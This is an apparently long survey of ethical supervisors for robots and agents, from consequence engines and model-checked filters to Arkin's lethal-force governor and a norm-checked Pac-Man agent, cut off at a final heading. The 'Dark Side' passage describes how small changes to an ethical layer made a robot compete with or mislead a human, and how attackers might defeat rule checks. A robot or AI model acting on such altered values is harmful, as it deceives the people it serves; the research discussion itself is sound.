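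A weighted sum has the same weakness as an ethical penalty in the reward. If a human's fall subtracts too few points, enough progress towards the goal outweighs it. Dennis and colleagues note that suitable weights can have the same effect as a veto, and that the e-puck software used such weights.

Even with good weights, the sum mixes task value with ethics, so its output doesn't show whether the chosen action was the only acceptable one or the most convenient of several ethically equal ones. Dennis and Fisher report that the Bristol group's next version, which Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) built on NAO humanoid robots, again combined its measures in a weighted sum.

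### Filtering for one party after another

Dennis and colleagues rebuilt the engine as a separate filter to make the ethical reasoning easier to verify. The designer ranks the affected parties by priority, in this case humans and then the robot. The filter applies strict priority to these parties instead of to values. It keeps the actions that are best for the first party, then the best of those for the next, and so on.

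Write $D_i(a)$ for the sum of the danger scores that action $a$ brings to party $i$, and let $F_0$ be the full set of candidates $A(s)$. Each step of the filter is

$$F_i=\{a\in F_{i-1}: D_i(a)\le D_i(a')\ \text{for every}\ a'\in F_{i-1}\}.$$

The supervisor returns the actions that remain after the last party, and the base agent takes the one that ends closest to the goal. At least one action in a finite set always has the lowest score, so no step can leave the set empty.

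Suppose a person is again walking towards the hole and the robot has these four candidates:

| Candidate action | Danger to human | Danger to robot | Distance left to goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block her path early | 4 | 4 | 3 m |
| Block her path late | 4 | 4 | 2 m |
| Block her at the edge of the hole | 4 | 14 | 1 m |
| Stand still | 10 | 0 | 2 m |

If the robot blocked her at the edge, it would collide with her and then fall into the hole, so its score is 4 + 10 = 14. Filtering by the human's scores removes standing still, and then filtering by the robot's scores removes blocking at the edge. Blocking early and blocking late tie, and the robot blocks late because that leaves it closer to its goal. The 2014 if-then rule would have stopped after the human's scores and returned all three blocking actions. A base agent that chose among them by distance to the goal would have blocked her at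 the edge and fallen into the hole.

Dennis and colleagues add up the scores partly so that the filter can treat several people as one party and minimize the number harmed. But if a collision scores 4 and a fall scores 10, three collisions total 12, so the filter would let one person fall into the hole to prevent three collisions. A designer who wants to avoid this has to give a fall a much higher score.

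### What model checking proved

Dennis and colleagues first model-checked the filter without a robot or an environment. They gave it four abstract actions, each of which could lead to any combination of four outcomes: the human in the hole, the robot in the hole, the human in a collision, and the robot in a collision. Each action therefore had 16 possible results, which gave 65,536 cases, and the model checker explored them all. This proved that the filter selects an action predicted to put the human in the hole only if every other action would do so too. It selects an action predicted to put the robot in the hole only if every other action would either do the same or harm the human.

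The proofs show that the filter follows its priorities, given the predictions it receives. To see what happens to people when the filter is used, Dennis and colleagues tested it in a simulation on a 5 by 5 grid with a hole in the centre. The robot and two humans started in a column along one side. At each step, the robot could move in a straight line to any square, and each human had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole.

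The model checker proved that the robot always reached its goal. It couldn't prove that the humans never fell into the hole, because a human sometimes did when the hole lay between them and the robot. It did prove the weaker property that a human never fell in if the robot detected the danger and had a safe path to that human.

The probabilistic checker PRISM calculated that human 1 never fell into the hole and human 2 fell in with a probability of 0.71875. The filter gave both humans the same priority, so this difference came from where the robot was standing. The robot could not detect any danger until a human had taken at least one step, so on its first move all the squares it could reach safely were ethically tied, and it chose between them by distance to the goal. It always went to the same far corner. From there, whenever both humans moved into danger together, the hole was between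 the robot and human 2. Dennis and colleagues note that the outcome would have been different if the robot had picked at random among the safe squares equally far from the hole.

While nobody was yet in danger, the filter left the robot's choice to its task, and that choice determined which human the robot could save. None of its decisions violated the proved properties. The 0.71875 figure doesn't match the e-puck results, and the grid is far too crude for it to be evidence about real robots. Still, the verification is unusual for machine ethics. Dyoub and Lisi (2025), in *A Fuzzy Approach to the Specification, Verification and Validation*, found that most implementations have only an informal evaluation or none, and they list this engine among the few exceptions.

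### Adding actions that the base agent never proposed

In the e-puck trials, the candidates covered the whole area around the hole, so they usually included a way to intervene. A robot in a larger or less tidy environment can't simulate every place it might go. To deal with this, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues gave the supervisor its own planner in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots* (2019).

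The ethical layer sits between the part of the controller that proposes tasks and the part that turns a task into movements. It first simulates the proposed tasks. If all of them would leave a human too close to danger, the planner predicts where the human is heading and adds three places where the robot could intercept them. One is the earliest point on the human's path that the robot can reach in time, and the other two are further along. The layer simulates these too, picks the best task overall, and logs its predictions and comparisons so that people can examine the decision later.

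The layer compares tasks in an order of priority taken from Asimov's laws, which Bremner and colleagues chose as a familiar test case while acknowledging their shortcomings. It first compares how far each task keeps the human from danger, then how close it brings the robot to an objective that a human has ordered, and then how far it keeps the robot from danger. It treats two tasks as equal on a measure if both are good enough, for example if both keep the human more than 1.5 m from a dangerous object. This differs from slack, which would ignore any small difference. If both tasks bring the human too close, the layer ranks the safer one higher even if the difference is a centimetre.

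The trials used two NAO robots, one of them playing the human, in a 3 by 2.5 m arena with one dangerous object and one safe object.

| Situation | What the robot did |
|---|---|
| Its own objective was the dangerous object | Went to the safe object instead |
| The "human" ordered it to the dangerous object | Went to the dangerous object |
| The "human" walked towards the dangerous object | Intercepted the "human", then went to the safe object |
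| The "human" walked towards the dangerous object and had ordered the robot there too | Intercepted the "human", then went to the dangerous object |

In the rescues, the robot compared five tasks: going to either of the two objects, or to one of the three interception points. Going to either object or to the last interception point would have let the "human" get too close to danger. The robot chose the earlier of the other two points, which kept the robot itself further from danger. The simulated walking times were wrong, so the robot approached from the side instead of head-on, but the "human" still stopped.

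A fifth trial added a rule favouring a longer wait at the interception point when the "human" was still far from danger. With a smaller danger zone, the robot intercepted closer to the dangerous object but directly on the path, because the extra waiting time made up for the errors. Bremner and colleagues describe one representative run for each situation, so the trials show that the layer can behave this way but not how often it does so.

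They also model-checked the decision module against three properties based on Asimov's laws. With two tasks to choose from, each proof took less than a minute and covered 1,192 states. With three tasks, they gave up after a week. They then assumed that the comparisons were consistent, so that, for instance, if task A is better than B and B is better than C, A is also better than C. Under that assumption, each proof took 64 to 76 hours and covered 1.7 million states.

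Without the assumption, the model checker quickly found cases in which the module chose nothing. The module looks for a task that beats all the others, and there is none if three tasks beat one another in a circle. Two tasks that tied for best on every measure would cause the same problem, and Bremner and colleagues assume that exact ties do not occur. The proofs cover up to three tasks, but the robot compared five in the rescue trials. The module compares tasks in pairs, so the properties probably still hold with five, but the model checker didn't establish this.

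### What the predictions leave out

The verified engines' choices are only as reliable as their simulators' predictions. The NAO layer assumes that a person walks in a straight line to some object, doesn't know which objects are dangerous, and stops when the robot is within half a metre. The robot would therefore block a technician who was on the way to repair the dangerous object.

Many ethical concerns also don't depend on anyone's physical position. Dennis and Fisher argue that simulation can't effectively establish risks to a person's autonomy and probably can't judge privacy within a family. In their example, a robot in a smoker's home might first have to find out whether the smoker knows the dangers, and if so, leave them alone. An engine that scored only physical harm wouldn't take the smoker's knowledge into account. Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot* includes a comment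 that the robot can attend to one kind of moral consideration, the consequences of its actions, without necessarily being able to choose the right action all things considered.

Another weakness is that the engine evaluates single actions rather than sequences. It may simulate an action for 10 seconds, but it doesn't check what options the robot will have afterwards, which is why the robot on the grid could move to a corner from which it couldn't reach human 2. With 30 actions at each step, there are 900 sequences of two actions, so looking two actions ahead would have required the e-puck's laptop to do about 30 times as much simulation in the same half second.

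The designer sets the priorities, and the filter of Dennis and colleagues can express only simple ones. Since humans come first, even the mildest harm to a human outweighs the destruction of the robot. The designer can't add an exception that lets the robot move slightly too close to someone to save itself. The severity of an outcome also can't depend on context. Dennis and colleagues expect this to cause trouble in homes, where privacy may conflict with a duty to report.

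### Estimating risk from a task description

*A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control*, the 2026 design for robot arms, doesn't simulate physical outcomes. A small language model reads a written description of the arm's task and estimates the probability $p$ that it is ethically unsafe. The model learned this from short descriptions of acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. The governor then calculates a risk score

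$$R=0.6\,p+0.2\,U+0.2\,V,$$

where $U$ is the model's uncertainty, defined as 1 minus the larger of its probabilities for "safe" and "unsafe", and $V$ is the variance of those two probabilities. If $R$ reaches a threshold, the arm moves to a safe pose. Otherwise it carries out the task. A task with $p=0.9$ has an uncertainty of 0.1 and a risk score of about 0.6.

This is a veto with a fixed fallback, because the governor never compares the task with an alternative. Oddly, the variance in the formula is highest when the model's prediction is most certain, so it slightly raises the risk score of tasks that the model rates as safe with high confidence.

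In tests, the model correctly classified 1,173 acceptable descriptions and 866 ethically sensitive ones, an accuracy of about 73%. It wrongly flagged 324 acceptable descriptions and missed 419 sensitive ones, about a third of all the sensitive descriptions. That is a high miss rate for the governor, which the paper calls a conservative safety filter. The model also overfitted. Its loss, a measure of error, fell from about 0.62 to below 0.05 on the training examples but rose from about 0.55 to nearly 1.75 on examples held back for validation. The tests used task descriptions and simulated scenarios, with no physical arm. A description such as "pass the scissors" doesn't include the position of anyone's fingers, and the paper presents the governor as an addition to ordinary physical safety controls.

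### Which harms are the agent's doing

Some moral rules concern the harm an agent causes, not all the harm that occurs. In *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics*, Sarmiento, Inoue and colleagues (2022) are designing an ethical supervisor that can apply such rules, and they argue that most earlier systems had no proper way to identify causes. Some systems define the harm as part of the action. In the trolley problem, where diverting a runaway trolley saves five people but kills one on another track, these systems treat pulling the lever as equivalent to shooting that person. Other systems compare the world before and after the action and attribute every change to the agent. If a hitman shoots one of the people before the trolley changes track, these systems attribute that death to the agent at the lever too.

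The main example has two factories on a lake that supplies a village with water. One makes loudspeakers and the other makes life-saving medicines, but the medicine factory's wastewater treatment has broken down. Wastewater from either factory is enough to make the water untreatable, so if both start production at the same time, the village loses its water. Under the "but-for" test used in law, an act causes a harm only if the harm would not have occurred without it. Either factory alone would have ruined the water, so by this test neither caused the harm.

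Sarmiento and colleagues instead formalize a test by the legal scholar Richard Wright. Under this test, a condition is a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the result. Each factory's production belongs to such a set, so both are causes. If the loudspeaker factory starts a few hours earlier and its wastewater has already polluted the lake, only its production is a cause.

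A consequence engine fails in the same kind of case as the but-for test. Suppose each factory has an engine, and each engine predicts that the other factory will start production. The villagers are then equally badly off whatever either factory does, so the if-then rule gives neither factory a reason to hold back. A norm against causing harm, combined with Wright's test, would forbid both from starting. But causation matters less in rescues, because the robot should stop a person from walking into a hole if it can, even though it doesn't cause them to walk there.

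Sarmiento and colleagues translate their definition into a logic program and prove that the program matches it exactly. The method assumes a deterministic world where time advances in discrete steps, so it would need to be extended for a robot with uncertain predictions. Identifying the causes also does not settle what is permissible, since patients might die if the medicine factory were stopped but not if the loudspeaker factory were.

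### Misuse of an ethical layer

Vanderelst and Winfield (2018), in *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, question whether anyone should build such supervisors into real robots. To protect people, a supervisor has to predict what they will do and what would be good or bad for them, and the same predictions can be used to exploit or harm them. In a demonstration with two NAO robots, one played a human choosing between two buttons, and the other was an assistant that knew which one was correct. The assistant pointed to the correct button when the "human" headed for the wrong one. While the rest of the program stayed the same, a small change to how the supervisor valued outcomes made the assistant compete with the "human" for the reward, and another made it mislead the "human".

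Vanderelst and Winfield consider several safeguards. Manufacturers would risk their reputations by selling such a robot, and ethical standards give them a further reason not to. Leaving out adjustable ethics settings would prevent users and technicians from changing a robot's ethics, by accident or on purpose. To guard against hackers, a manufacturer could encrypt the rules or have the robot verify them with a secure server and switch off its ethical layer if the check failed. Vanderelst and Winfield think determined attackers could still get through, for example by stealing the keys. They conclude that even strong governance leaves serious doubts about putting ethical decision-making into safety-critical robots such as driverless cars. Two years earlier, Winfield had thought the benefits outweighed the risks. He wrote in 2025 that there were still no ethical robots in real-world use, so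 the objection remains largely untested in practice.

An attacker who can rewrite the ethical layer can probably rewrite the rest of the controller too. Vanderelst and Winfield agree that robots without explicit ethics are also vulnerable, but they argue that turning those robots into weapons takes much more work, because an ethical layer lets a few rules control the robot's behaviour. This seems right for a layer that models people and plans its own interventions, like the one Bremner and colleagues built. It applies less to a filter that can only remove actions. An attacker who reversed such a filter could make the base agent take the most harmful action on its list, but couldn't add a worse one.

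## Filtering options with explicit norms

The laws of war protect hospitals as such, regardless of how many casualties a simulator might predict from an attack. A supervisor can apply such a rule by checking a description of each action against a written norm. Ronald Arkin's group designed an ethical governor for armed robots that works this way.

### A governor for armed robots

Arkin's governor is named after the device that James Watt added to the steam engine to keep it running within safe limits. The governor sits between the software that controls the robot and the hardware that carries out its commands, and it evaluates every lethal action before the robot can take it.

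Its norm base is a set of constraints, each either a prohibition or an obligation. Each constraint has a description for the human operator, a switch that makes it active or inactive for a given mission, and a logical condition. For example, the prohibition on attacking cultural property applies if the robot has identified the target with enough certainty and the target is close to a cultural landmark. Constraints from the laws of war stay in long-term memory, and changing them requires two-key permission. Constraints from the rules of engagement, the military's instructions on the use of force in a particular operation, go into short-term memory.

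When the control software proposes an attack, the governor converts the sensor readings and mission data into statements such as "the target is inside the designated zone". It then evaluates the prohibitions $P$ and the obligations $O$ that are active. The attack can go ahead only if

$$\text{no condition in } P \text{ is true, and at least one condition in } O \text{ is true.}$$

Otherwise the governor suppresses the attack, the robot continues its mission, and the operator learns which constraint was responsible. A lethal action must therefore be obligatory as well as permissible. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009) defend this requirement in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, arguing that explicit orders about what to attack make it easier to say who is responsible for the result.

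An attack that passes both tests goes on to a proportionality step, which searches for a suitable weapon and a position from which to release it. The governor starts with the weapon most likely to destroy the target. It discards positions that would violate a prohibition and keeps the remaining one with the least predicted collateral damage. If that damage is acceptable given the target's military importance, the search ends. If not, the governor tries the next most effective weapon, and it suppresses the attack if it runs out of weapons. Military importance is rated from 1 to 5. Level 1 permits no collateral damage, level 2 permits a low amount, and only level 5 permits a high amount.

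Arkin's group demonstrated the governor on a simulated drone whose control software tried to attack every enemy it identified. In one scenario, enemy soldiers were attending a funeral in a cemetery, and the governor suppressed the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In another, a convoy had stopped between a hospital, an apartment building and a taxi, and the rules of engagement required an attack on convoys. The governor rejected release positions that would have damaged the hospital, which was prohibited, or the apartment building, where the collateral damage would have been too high. It chose a bomb and a release position that spared both buildings but might have killed the people in the taxi.

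The proportionality step puts the task first and accepts an option if its damage is acceptable. In the prototype's invented statistics, the bomb was 90% effective against a small convoy and endangered non-combatants within 2,000 feet. A missile was 20% effective and endangered them within 20 feet. The missile might have spared the taxi, but the governor did not need to evaluate it once the bomb's damage was acceptable. A supervisor that kept only the ethically best options would have compared the two.

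Dennis and Fisher point out that Arkin's group assumed robots could identify targets accurately in the confusion of war, and that the test scenarios supplied this information in advance. Schneier (2008), in *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*, quotes Arkin describing the early work as "very preliminary and subject to major revision".

The governor was one of four parts of a larger design. According to Just Security's *Ronald C. Arkin*, a second part limits the robot to ethical behaviours before it selects one, a third updates the constraints after the robot has acted, and a fourth helps to assign responsibility to a human. Arkin's group later reused the governor in health care. People with Parkinson's disease often lose control of their facial muscles, so caregivers can misread them. Dennis and Fisher describe a version that monitors the conversation between patient and caregiver for signs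 such as raised voices, then selects an intervention such as a remark or a gesture. This governor has to generate its own actions because it receives no proposed actions to veto.

### Matthias's objection

In *Algorithmic moral control of war robots*, the philosopher Andreas Matthias (2011) denies that a governor of this kind captures morality at all, and argues that the comparison with the steam engine is misleading. Watt's governor corrects deviations from a set speed. If ethics worked the same way, every situation would have a correct action, and morality would consist of steering back towards it. Matthias thinks this leaves out the central role of conscience and dissent.

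He also sees a conflict of interest. The owner of a steam engine wants its governor to work, but an army might gain from a governor that fails to stop an attack. Finally, he argues that the design doesn't distinguish between laws, the rules of just war, rules of engagement and moral rules.

In an interview with Reisener and Lehr (2012), *Wir müssten schon über ein alternatives Universum reden*, Matthias cites two rules of engagement from the Kosovo conflict. One protected civilians and civilian objects from attack. The other made enemy aircraft flying over enemy territory a legitimate target, which Matthias reads as including civilian aircraft. He adds that unelected military officials write such rules in secret, and that outsiders cannot check whether a machine's code follows them. Human soldiers can also refuse immoral orders, as some did in Nazi Germany and during the Arab Spring, but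 he expects machines would have obeyed.

The contradiction is the easiest of these points to answer. Arkin's governor evaluates prohibitions first, so the rule protecting civilian objects would block an attack on an airliner even if the other rule allowed it, provided the robot recognized the airliner as civilian. Legal rules often conflict, and a logic can handle this if someone has decided which rule takes precedence.

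The point about dissent is harder, because the governor can refuse an order only on grounds that someone has already written into its constraints. Arkin and colleagues insist that a robot must be able to refuse an unethical order, and a governor that suppresses an attack does so in a sense. But it has no basis for refusing an order that is lawful but wrong, as a soldier could. A human can also override a constraint after a warning, as long as that person accepts responsibility. Matthias seems right that the governor enforces rules and does not make moral judgements, and the same is true of any supervisor that only applies a norm base.

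Enforcing rules could still be worthwhile. Arkin argues that autonomous weapons could behave more ethically than human soldiers. One reason his group gives is that a robot doesn't need to defend itself, so it can prioritize civilian lives over its own survival. In the interview, Matthias concedes that a machine might do better than a human if independent people wrote its rules, the code were public and everyone agreed on how to behave in war. He doesn't believe any of these conditions hold.

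Better logic wouldn't resolve the conflict of interest. Arkin and colleagues propose a "responsibility advisor", which makes the operator read and accept every obligation that authorizes lethal force, one checkbox at a time, before the mission starts. This clarifies whom to hold responsible within the military, but it doesn't let outsiders inspect the rules. An army could at least publish written constraints, though it has little reason to.

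### Rules that give way to other rules

The governor's prototype encoded its constraints in ordinary propositional logic, which requires each rule's condition to include its exceptions. This becomes awkward as exceptions multiply. Neufeld and colleagues instead built their normative supervisor on defeasible deontic logic. "Defeasible" means the logic can withdraw a conclusion when new facts count against it.

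Suppose a hospital has norms about when its delivery robot may enter patients' rooms. In the table, a subscript $O$ means that the rule's conclusion is an obligation, and $\neg$ means "not". A prohibition on entering is therefore written as an obligation not to enter.

| Element | Example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Strict rule | $\text{isolation}\rightarrow_O\neg\text{enter}$ | The robot must stay out of isolation rooms, without exception |
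| Defeasible rule | $r_1:\ \text{night}\Rightarrow_O\neg\text{enter}$ | It must stay out at night, unless something counts against this |
| Defeater | $\text{invited}\leadsto_O\text{enter}$ | An invitation lifts the night-time prohibition but creates no duty to enter |
| Priority | $r_2:\ \text{fallen}\Rightarrow_O\text{enter}$, with $r_2>r_1$ | It must enter if the patient has fallen, even at night |

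In this logic, an action is weakly permitted if no prohibition on it follows from the rules, and strongly permitted if a defeater explicitly makes an exception for it. During the day, the robot is weakly permitted to enter an ordinary room because no rule applies. At night it needs an invitation, which gives it strong permission.

Deriving an obligation resembles a short debate:

1. There must be a strict or defeasible rule for the obligation whose conditions hold.
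2. The program looks for every rule that supports the opposite.
3. Each opposing rule must either have a condition that doesn't hold or lose to a higher-priority rule on the first side that does apply.

If a patient falls at night, $r_2$ is a reason to enter and $r_1$ is a reason not to. $r_2$ has priority, so the robot is obliged to enter. But if the patient is in an isolation room, the strict rule keeps the robot out, so designers should make a rule strict only if they are sure it has no exceptions. If they forget to rank $r_1$ and $r_2$, neither obligation follows. When Neufeld's supervisor finds an unresolved conflict, it returns no compliant action and uses its procedure for choosing a lesser evil.

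The theorem prover SPINdle does this reasoning in time proportional to the size of the rule set, and it can list the rules it used to reach a conclusion. Designers of shields usually calculate in advance which actions are safe, but this supervisor applies the norms before every move, so its operators can change them while the agent is running.

### From a norm about ghosts to a list of moves

Neufeld and colleagues tested the supervisor on Pac-Man, a game in which the player moves through a maze eating food pellets while two ghosts wander around at random. A pellet is worth 10 points, clearing the maze earns 500, every move costs 1, and losing to a ghost costs 500. Two special "power pellets" make the ghosts scared for a while. Pac-Man can then eat them for 200 points each. The "vegan" version adds one norm, that Pac-Man must not eat ghosts:

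$$\text{vegan}:\ \Rightarrow_O\neg\text{eat}$$

This rule has no conditions, so it always applies. But "eat" isn't one of Pac-Man's actions, which are North, South, East, West and Stop. The norm base therefore also needs constitutive norms, which specify that in a certain context one thing counts as another. At an auction, for instance, raising a hand counts as making a bid. In the game, moving north counts as eating a ghost if the ghost is scared and within range of the cell to the north. A ban on eating then implies a ban on moving north:

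$$\text{scared},\ \text{inNorthRange},\ O(\neg\text{eat})\Rightarrow_O\neg\text{North}$$

Pac-Man can't predict where a ghost will go, so the designers chose a cautious definition of range. A ghost is in range of a move if it is at most one horizontal or vertical step from the cell where Pac-Man would end up. The 2022 version defines the distance as exactly one step. Taken literally, that would allow Pac-Man to move onto the ghost's own cell, so the 2021 wording of Neufeld and colleagues, "one or fewer", works better.

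Suppose Pac-Man is in column 4, row 3, written (4, 3), with a wall to the south. A scared blue ghost is at (4, 5) and a scared orange one is at (6, 3). The task values in this example are invented.

| Move | New cell | Steps to blue ghost | Steps to orange ghost | Task value | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | (4, 4) | 1 | 3 | 310 | Forbidden |
| East | (5, 3) | 3 | 1 | 290 | Forbidden |
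| West | (3, 3) | 3 | 3 | 180 | Allowed |
| Stop | (4, 3) | 2 | 2 | 150 | Allowed |

Before the move, the agent sends the supervisor the positions of all three characters, whether the ghosts are scared, and the four possible actions. A translator turns the positions into facts such as $\text{pacman}_{4,3}$ and $\text{blue}_{4,5}$. It also generates the constitutive norms relevant to these positions, such as one under which a blue ghost at (4, 5) counts as in range to the north. Generating only these norms is faster than giving the theorem prover a full set for the whole maze.

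SPINdle then derives the ban on eating from the vegan norm, and uses that ban to derive the bans on moving north and east. No rule forbids moving west or stopping, so both are weakly permitted. The supervisor removes the forbidden moves and returns the other two, and the policy picks west because it has the higher task value. Without the supervisor, Pac-Man would have gone north and may well have eaten the blue ghost.

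Here the supervisor returns all the permissible actions rather than only the ethically best ones. It doesn't check whether West is ethically better than Stop, although West takes Pac-Man further from both ghosts.

### What happened in a thousand games

Neufeld and colleagues trained two policies on 250 games each, without any norms. The "hungry" policy learned to chase scared ghosts for points. The "safe" policy learned to avoid all ghosts, because its training didn't distinguish between scared and dangerous ones. Each row of the table covers 1,000 games.

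| Policy | Norm base | Games won | Average score | Blue ghosts eaten per game | Orange ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | None | 90.9% | 1607.6 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Hungry | Vegan | 90.7% | 1209.86 | 0.023 | 0.02 |
| Safe | None | 90.5% | 1208.11 | 0.007 | 0.06 |
| Safe | Vegan | 91.4% | 1216.67 | 0.005 | 0.015 |
| Hungry | Vegetarian | 89.3% | 1343.8 | 0.00 | 0.79 |

The supervisor reduced the number of ghosts that the hungry policy ate from about 1,740 to 43. It also lowered the agent's score by almost 400 points per game but had no visible effect on how often the agent won, since a difference of two games in 1,000 is well within chance. About 340 of the lost points are the rewards for eating ghosts. The rest probably comes mostly from detours and waiting, because the agent loses a point with every move.

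In an earlier study by another group, an agent trained from the start to avoid eating ghosts did about as well. Over 100 games, it averaged 0.03 ghosts eaten and a score of 1268.5 per game. Both figures are slightly better than the supervised hungry policy's, but 0.03 per game is only three ghosts in total.

In almost all of the remaining violations, Pac-Man was in a corridor or a corner with a scared ghost on each side, so he risked eating one whether he moved or stood still. The only exception in 2,000 games happened in a dead end with a ghost at its entrance. Neufeld and colleagues prove that these are the only two situations in the vegan game where no compliant action exists, so the supervisor had to pick a lesser evil.

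The supervisor never missed a compliant move, but it did nothing to keep Pac-Man out of corridors where it might get trapped, which depended on the policy. Under the same norm, Pac-Man ate 43 ghosts with the hungry policy and 20 with the safe one, presumably because the hungry policy kept steering it towards them. The highest score by a supervised hungry agent was 1708. The maximum without eating a ghost is 1370, so the agent must have eaten at least two in that game.

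The first tests, published in 2021, had suggested full compliance. A hungry agent with less training played 100 games under the vegan norm without eating any ghosts. At the rate measured later, it would have eaten about four. The agents were not identical, but 100 games is too few to measure violations this rare.

The vegetarian variant forbids eating the blue ghost but allows eating the orange one, so the designers deleted the rule about the orange ghost. Without retraining, the agent went back to eating orange ghosts almost as often as before and ate no blue ones in 1,000 games.

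On an ordinary laptop, SPINdle took 1.1 milliseconds on average, and at most 97 milliseconds, to reach its conclusions from rule sets that rarely exceeded 50 rules. When there was no compliant move, evaluating the alternatives took another 45.6 milliseconds on average. This is fast enough for Pac-Man, but Neufeld and colleagues expect difficulties for agents that must process large amounts of data very quickly, because the agent consults the supervisor before every action.

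### Who writes the norms, and what they leave out

An early batch of 100 vegetarian games exposed a gap in the norm base. Pac-Man and the blue ghost moved onto a power pellet at the same moment. The ghost wasn't scared when Pac-Man chose its move, so the move didn't count as eating a ghost. But the game makes the ghosts scared as soon as Pac-Man reaches the pellet, before it determines who eats whom, so Pac-Man ate the blue ghost without violating any norm.

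The designers found the cause in the supervisor's records. They marked four places in the maze as dangerous and added a norm against entering them when a ghost was near. In the next 100 games, Pac-Man ate no blue ghosts. In the later batches of 1,000 games it ate none even without the extra norm, probably because a better-trained agent seldom went near those places. So the tests can't show how much the norm helps, although it gives some protection in rare cases. Such norms need care, because a version that marked whole regions as dangerous made the game impossible to win.

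When no norm covers an action, the supervisor's default determines whether the agent may take it. In Neufeld's design, any action the norm base doesn't forbid is weakly permitted, so a missing norm lets a harmful action through. Arkin's governor has the opposite default for lethal force, which it suppresses unless an obligation calls for it, so a missing obligation makes the robot hold its fire. This works because the governor restricts only one kind of action and the robot always has the option of not attacking. A hospital robot that needed explicit authorization for every movement would stand still most of the time. Designers could combine the two defaults, using the cautious one for a few dangerous kinds of action and the permissive one for everything else.

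People can introduce errors both when they write a norm and when they translate it into logic. Arkin and colleagues hold those who write the rules of engagement and those who translate them responsible for the result. They note that badly worded or badly communicated rules have already contributed to unnecessary deaths among human soldiers. Translation also involves ethical decisions that are easy to overlook. "Pac-Man must not eat ghosts" doesn't specify how much risk of eating one is acceptable. The designers settled that through their definition of range, which forbids many moves that would be harmless because the ghost moves away. For a robot working near people, the equivalent definition would determine how close it may come to them, and an engineer might choose that distance without anyone else noticing.

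Neufeld and colleagues ask whether machine ethicists and engineers have the right to make such decisions. Their supervisor accepts any norm base expressible in the logic but has no procedure for deciding whose norms to include.

### Jiminy: a norm base for each stakeholder

Beishui Liao, Marija Slavkovik and Leendert van der Torre designed Jiminy, an advisory module for autonomous systems, to deal with this question. It is named after the cricket who acts as Pinocchio's conscience. Neufeld's supervisor has one norm base, whose author resolves conflicts in advance by assigning priorities. Jiminy instead has a separate set of norms for each stakeholder, such as the manufacturer, the user and the legal authorities, and looks for an agreement among them when their norms lead to different recommendations.

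It uses formal argumentation, in which norms and facts support arguments and some arguments attack others. In the simplest version, an argument is acceptable if nothing attacks it, or if acceptable arguments defeat all of its attackers. Suppose the hospital robot smells cigarette smoke in a patient's room. The patient's norms include privacy, so they support keeping quiet. The hospital's norms tell the robot to report fire hazards. Jiminy has three ways to resolve such a dilemma, and it uses the third only if the first two fail:

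1. It examines how the stakeholders' arguments relate to one another. If the patient's argument assumes that the smoking affects nobody else, and the hospital can show that there is someone in the next bed, the patient's argument fails.
2. It combines the stakeholders' norms. The hospital's norms might not mention cigarettes, while the manufacturer's norms specify that smoke near an oxygen supply counts as a fire hazard. Together they support a report that neither set would support alone.
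3. It applies rules about which stakeholder takes precedence in which context. For example, the hospital might prevail in matters of fire safety and the patient in matters of diet.

Neufeld's supervisor and Jiminy both reason by argument and counterargument. They differ mainly in whose rules they use and when they settle conflicts. If the hospital changes its policy, Jiminy's designers can replace the hospital's norms without changing the patient's. With a single norm base, designers might have to review every priority that involves the changed rule. Jiminy can also explain a decision by identifying the stakeholder whose argument prevailed.

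However, somebody still has to choose the stakeholders and write the precedence rules, and those rules settle the hardest cases. Patients are also unlikely to write norms in a formal language, so the hospital or the manufacturer would probably do it for them. This brings back a milder form of the conflict of interest that Matthias saw in the military.

There is also much less evidence about how argumentation works with a trained agent. In 2022, Neufeld and colleagues knew of no work combining it with reinforcement learning, but Alcaraz's π-NoCCHIO has since done so.

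## Choosing when every option breaks a norm

Suppose the hospital robot is in a narrow corridor at night when a resuscitation team runs towards it with a bed. Each of its three candidate actions breaks at least one norm. The task values are invented.

| Candidate action | Norms it breaks | Number broken | Task value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay put | Never obstruct an emergency | 1 | 4 |
| Reverse into a ward | Don't enter wards at night; don't stop in a doorway | 2 | 2 |
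| Squeeze past a patient | Do nothing that could knock a patient over | 1 | 9 |

A supervisor that only vetoes would remove all three candidate actions and return an empty set. The robot would then probably stay where it is, since robots without a command usually do nothing. But staying put is one of the actions the supervisor just vetoed, and it blocks the team. Stopping is a safe fallback only where it harms nobody. Arkin's governor could rely on stopping because the robot always had the option of not attacking.

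The same problem arises when scared ghosts trap Pac-Man in the game that Neufeld and colleagues used. Stopping counts as a move, and the ban on eating ghosts forbids it too, because a ghost one step away might move onto his cell. This can happen only in corridors, corners and dead ends, because two ghosts can't block three open directions.

### Counting rules for and against each move

When no move complies with the norms, the supervisor runs a second procedure, which its designers call the lesser-evil algorithm:

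1. It takes one possible move and adds an obligation to make that move to the facts.
2. It runs the theorem prover. Any rule that forbids the move now conflicts with a fact, so the prover's log marks that rule as defeated. The log marks the other rules whose conditions hold as applied. Rules whose conditions don't hold are ignored.
3. It calculates a score for the move:

$$\text{score}=\#\text{applied}-\#\text{defeated}$$

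4. After repeating this for every move, it returns all the moves with the highest score, and the policy chooses among them.

If the same rules apply to every move, the move that breaks the fewest scores highest. Neufeld and colleagues took the idea from Kumārila, a seventh-century Indian scholar of the Mīmāṃsā school. He resolved conflicts between commands in the Vedas by preferring the one that conflicted with the fewest others.

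In one trapped position, taken from a game log, Pac-Man could go west, go east or stop. One scared ghost was directly to the east, and another was around the corner to the northwest. Two rules banned eating the ghosts, one for each ghost, and three bans on moves followed from those rules.

| Assumed move | Ghost within one step | Applied | Defeated | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West | The one around the corner | 4 | 1 | 3 |
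| East | The one to the east | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Stop | The one to the east | 4 | 1 | 3 |

All three moves tie, so the supervisor returns all three. The score doesn't reflect how likely each move is to end with Pac-Man eating a ghost. Going east takes him onto the ghost's current cell, while if he stops, he eats the ghost only if it comes to him. The "hungry" policy earns points for eating ghosts, so it may well pick the riskiest of the three.

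### What the count misses

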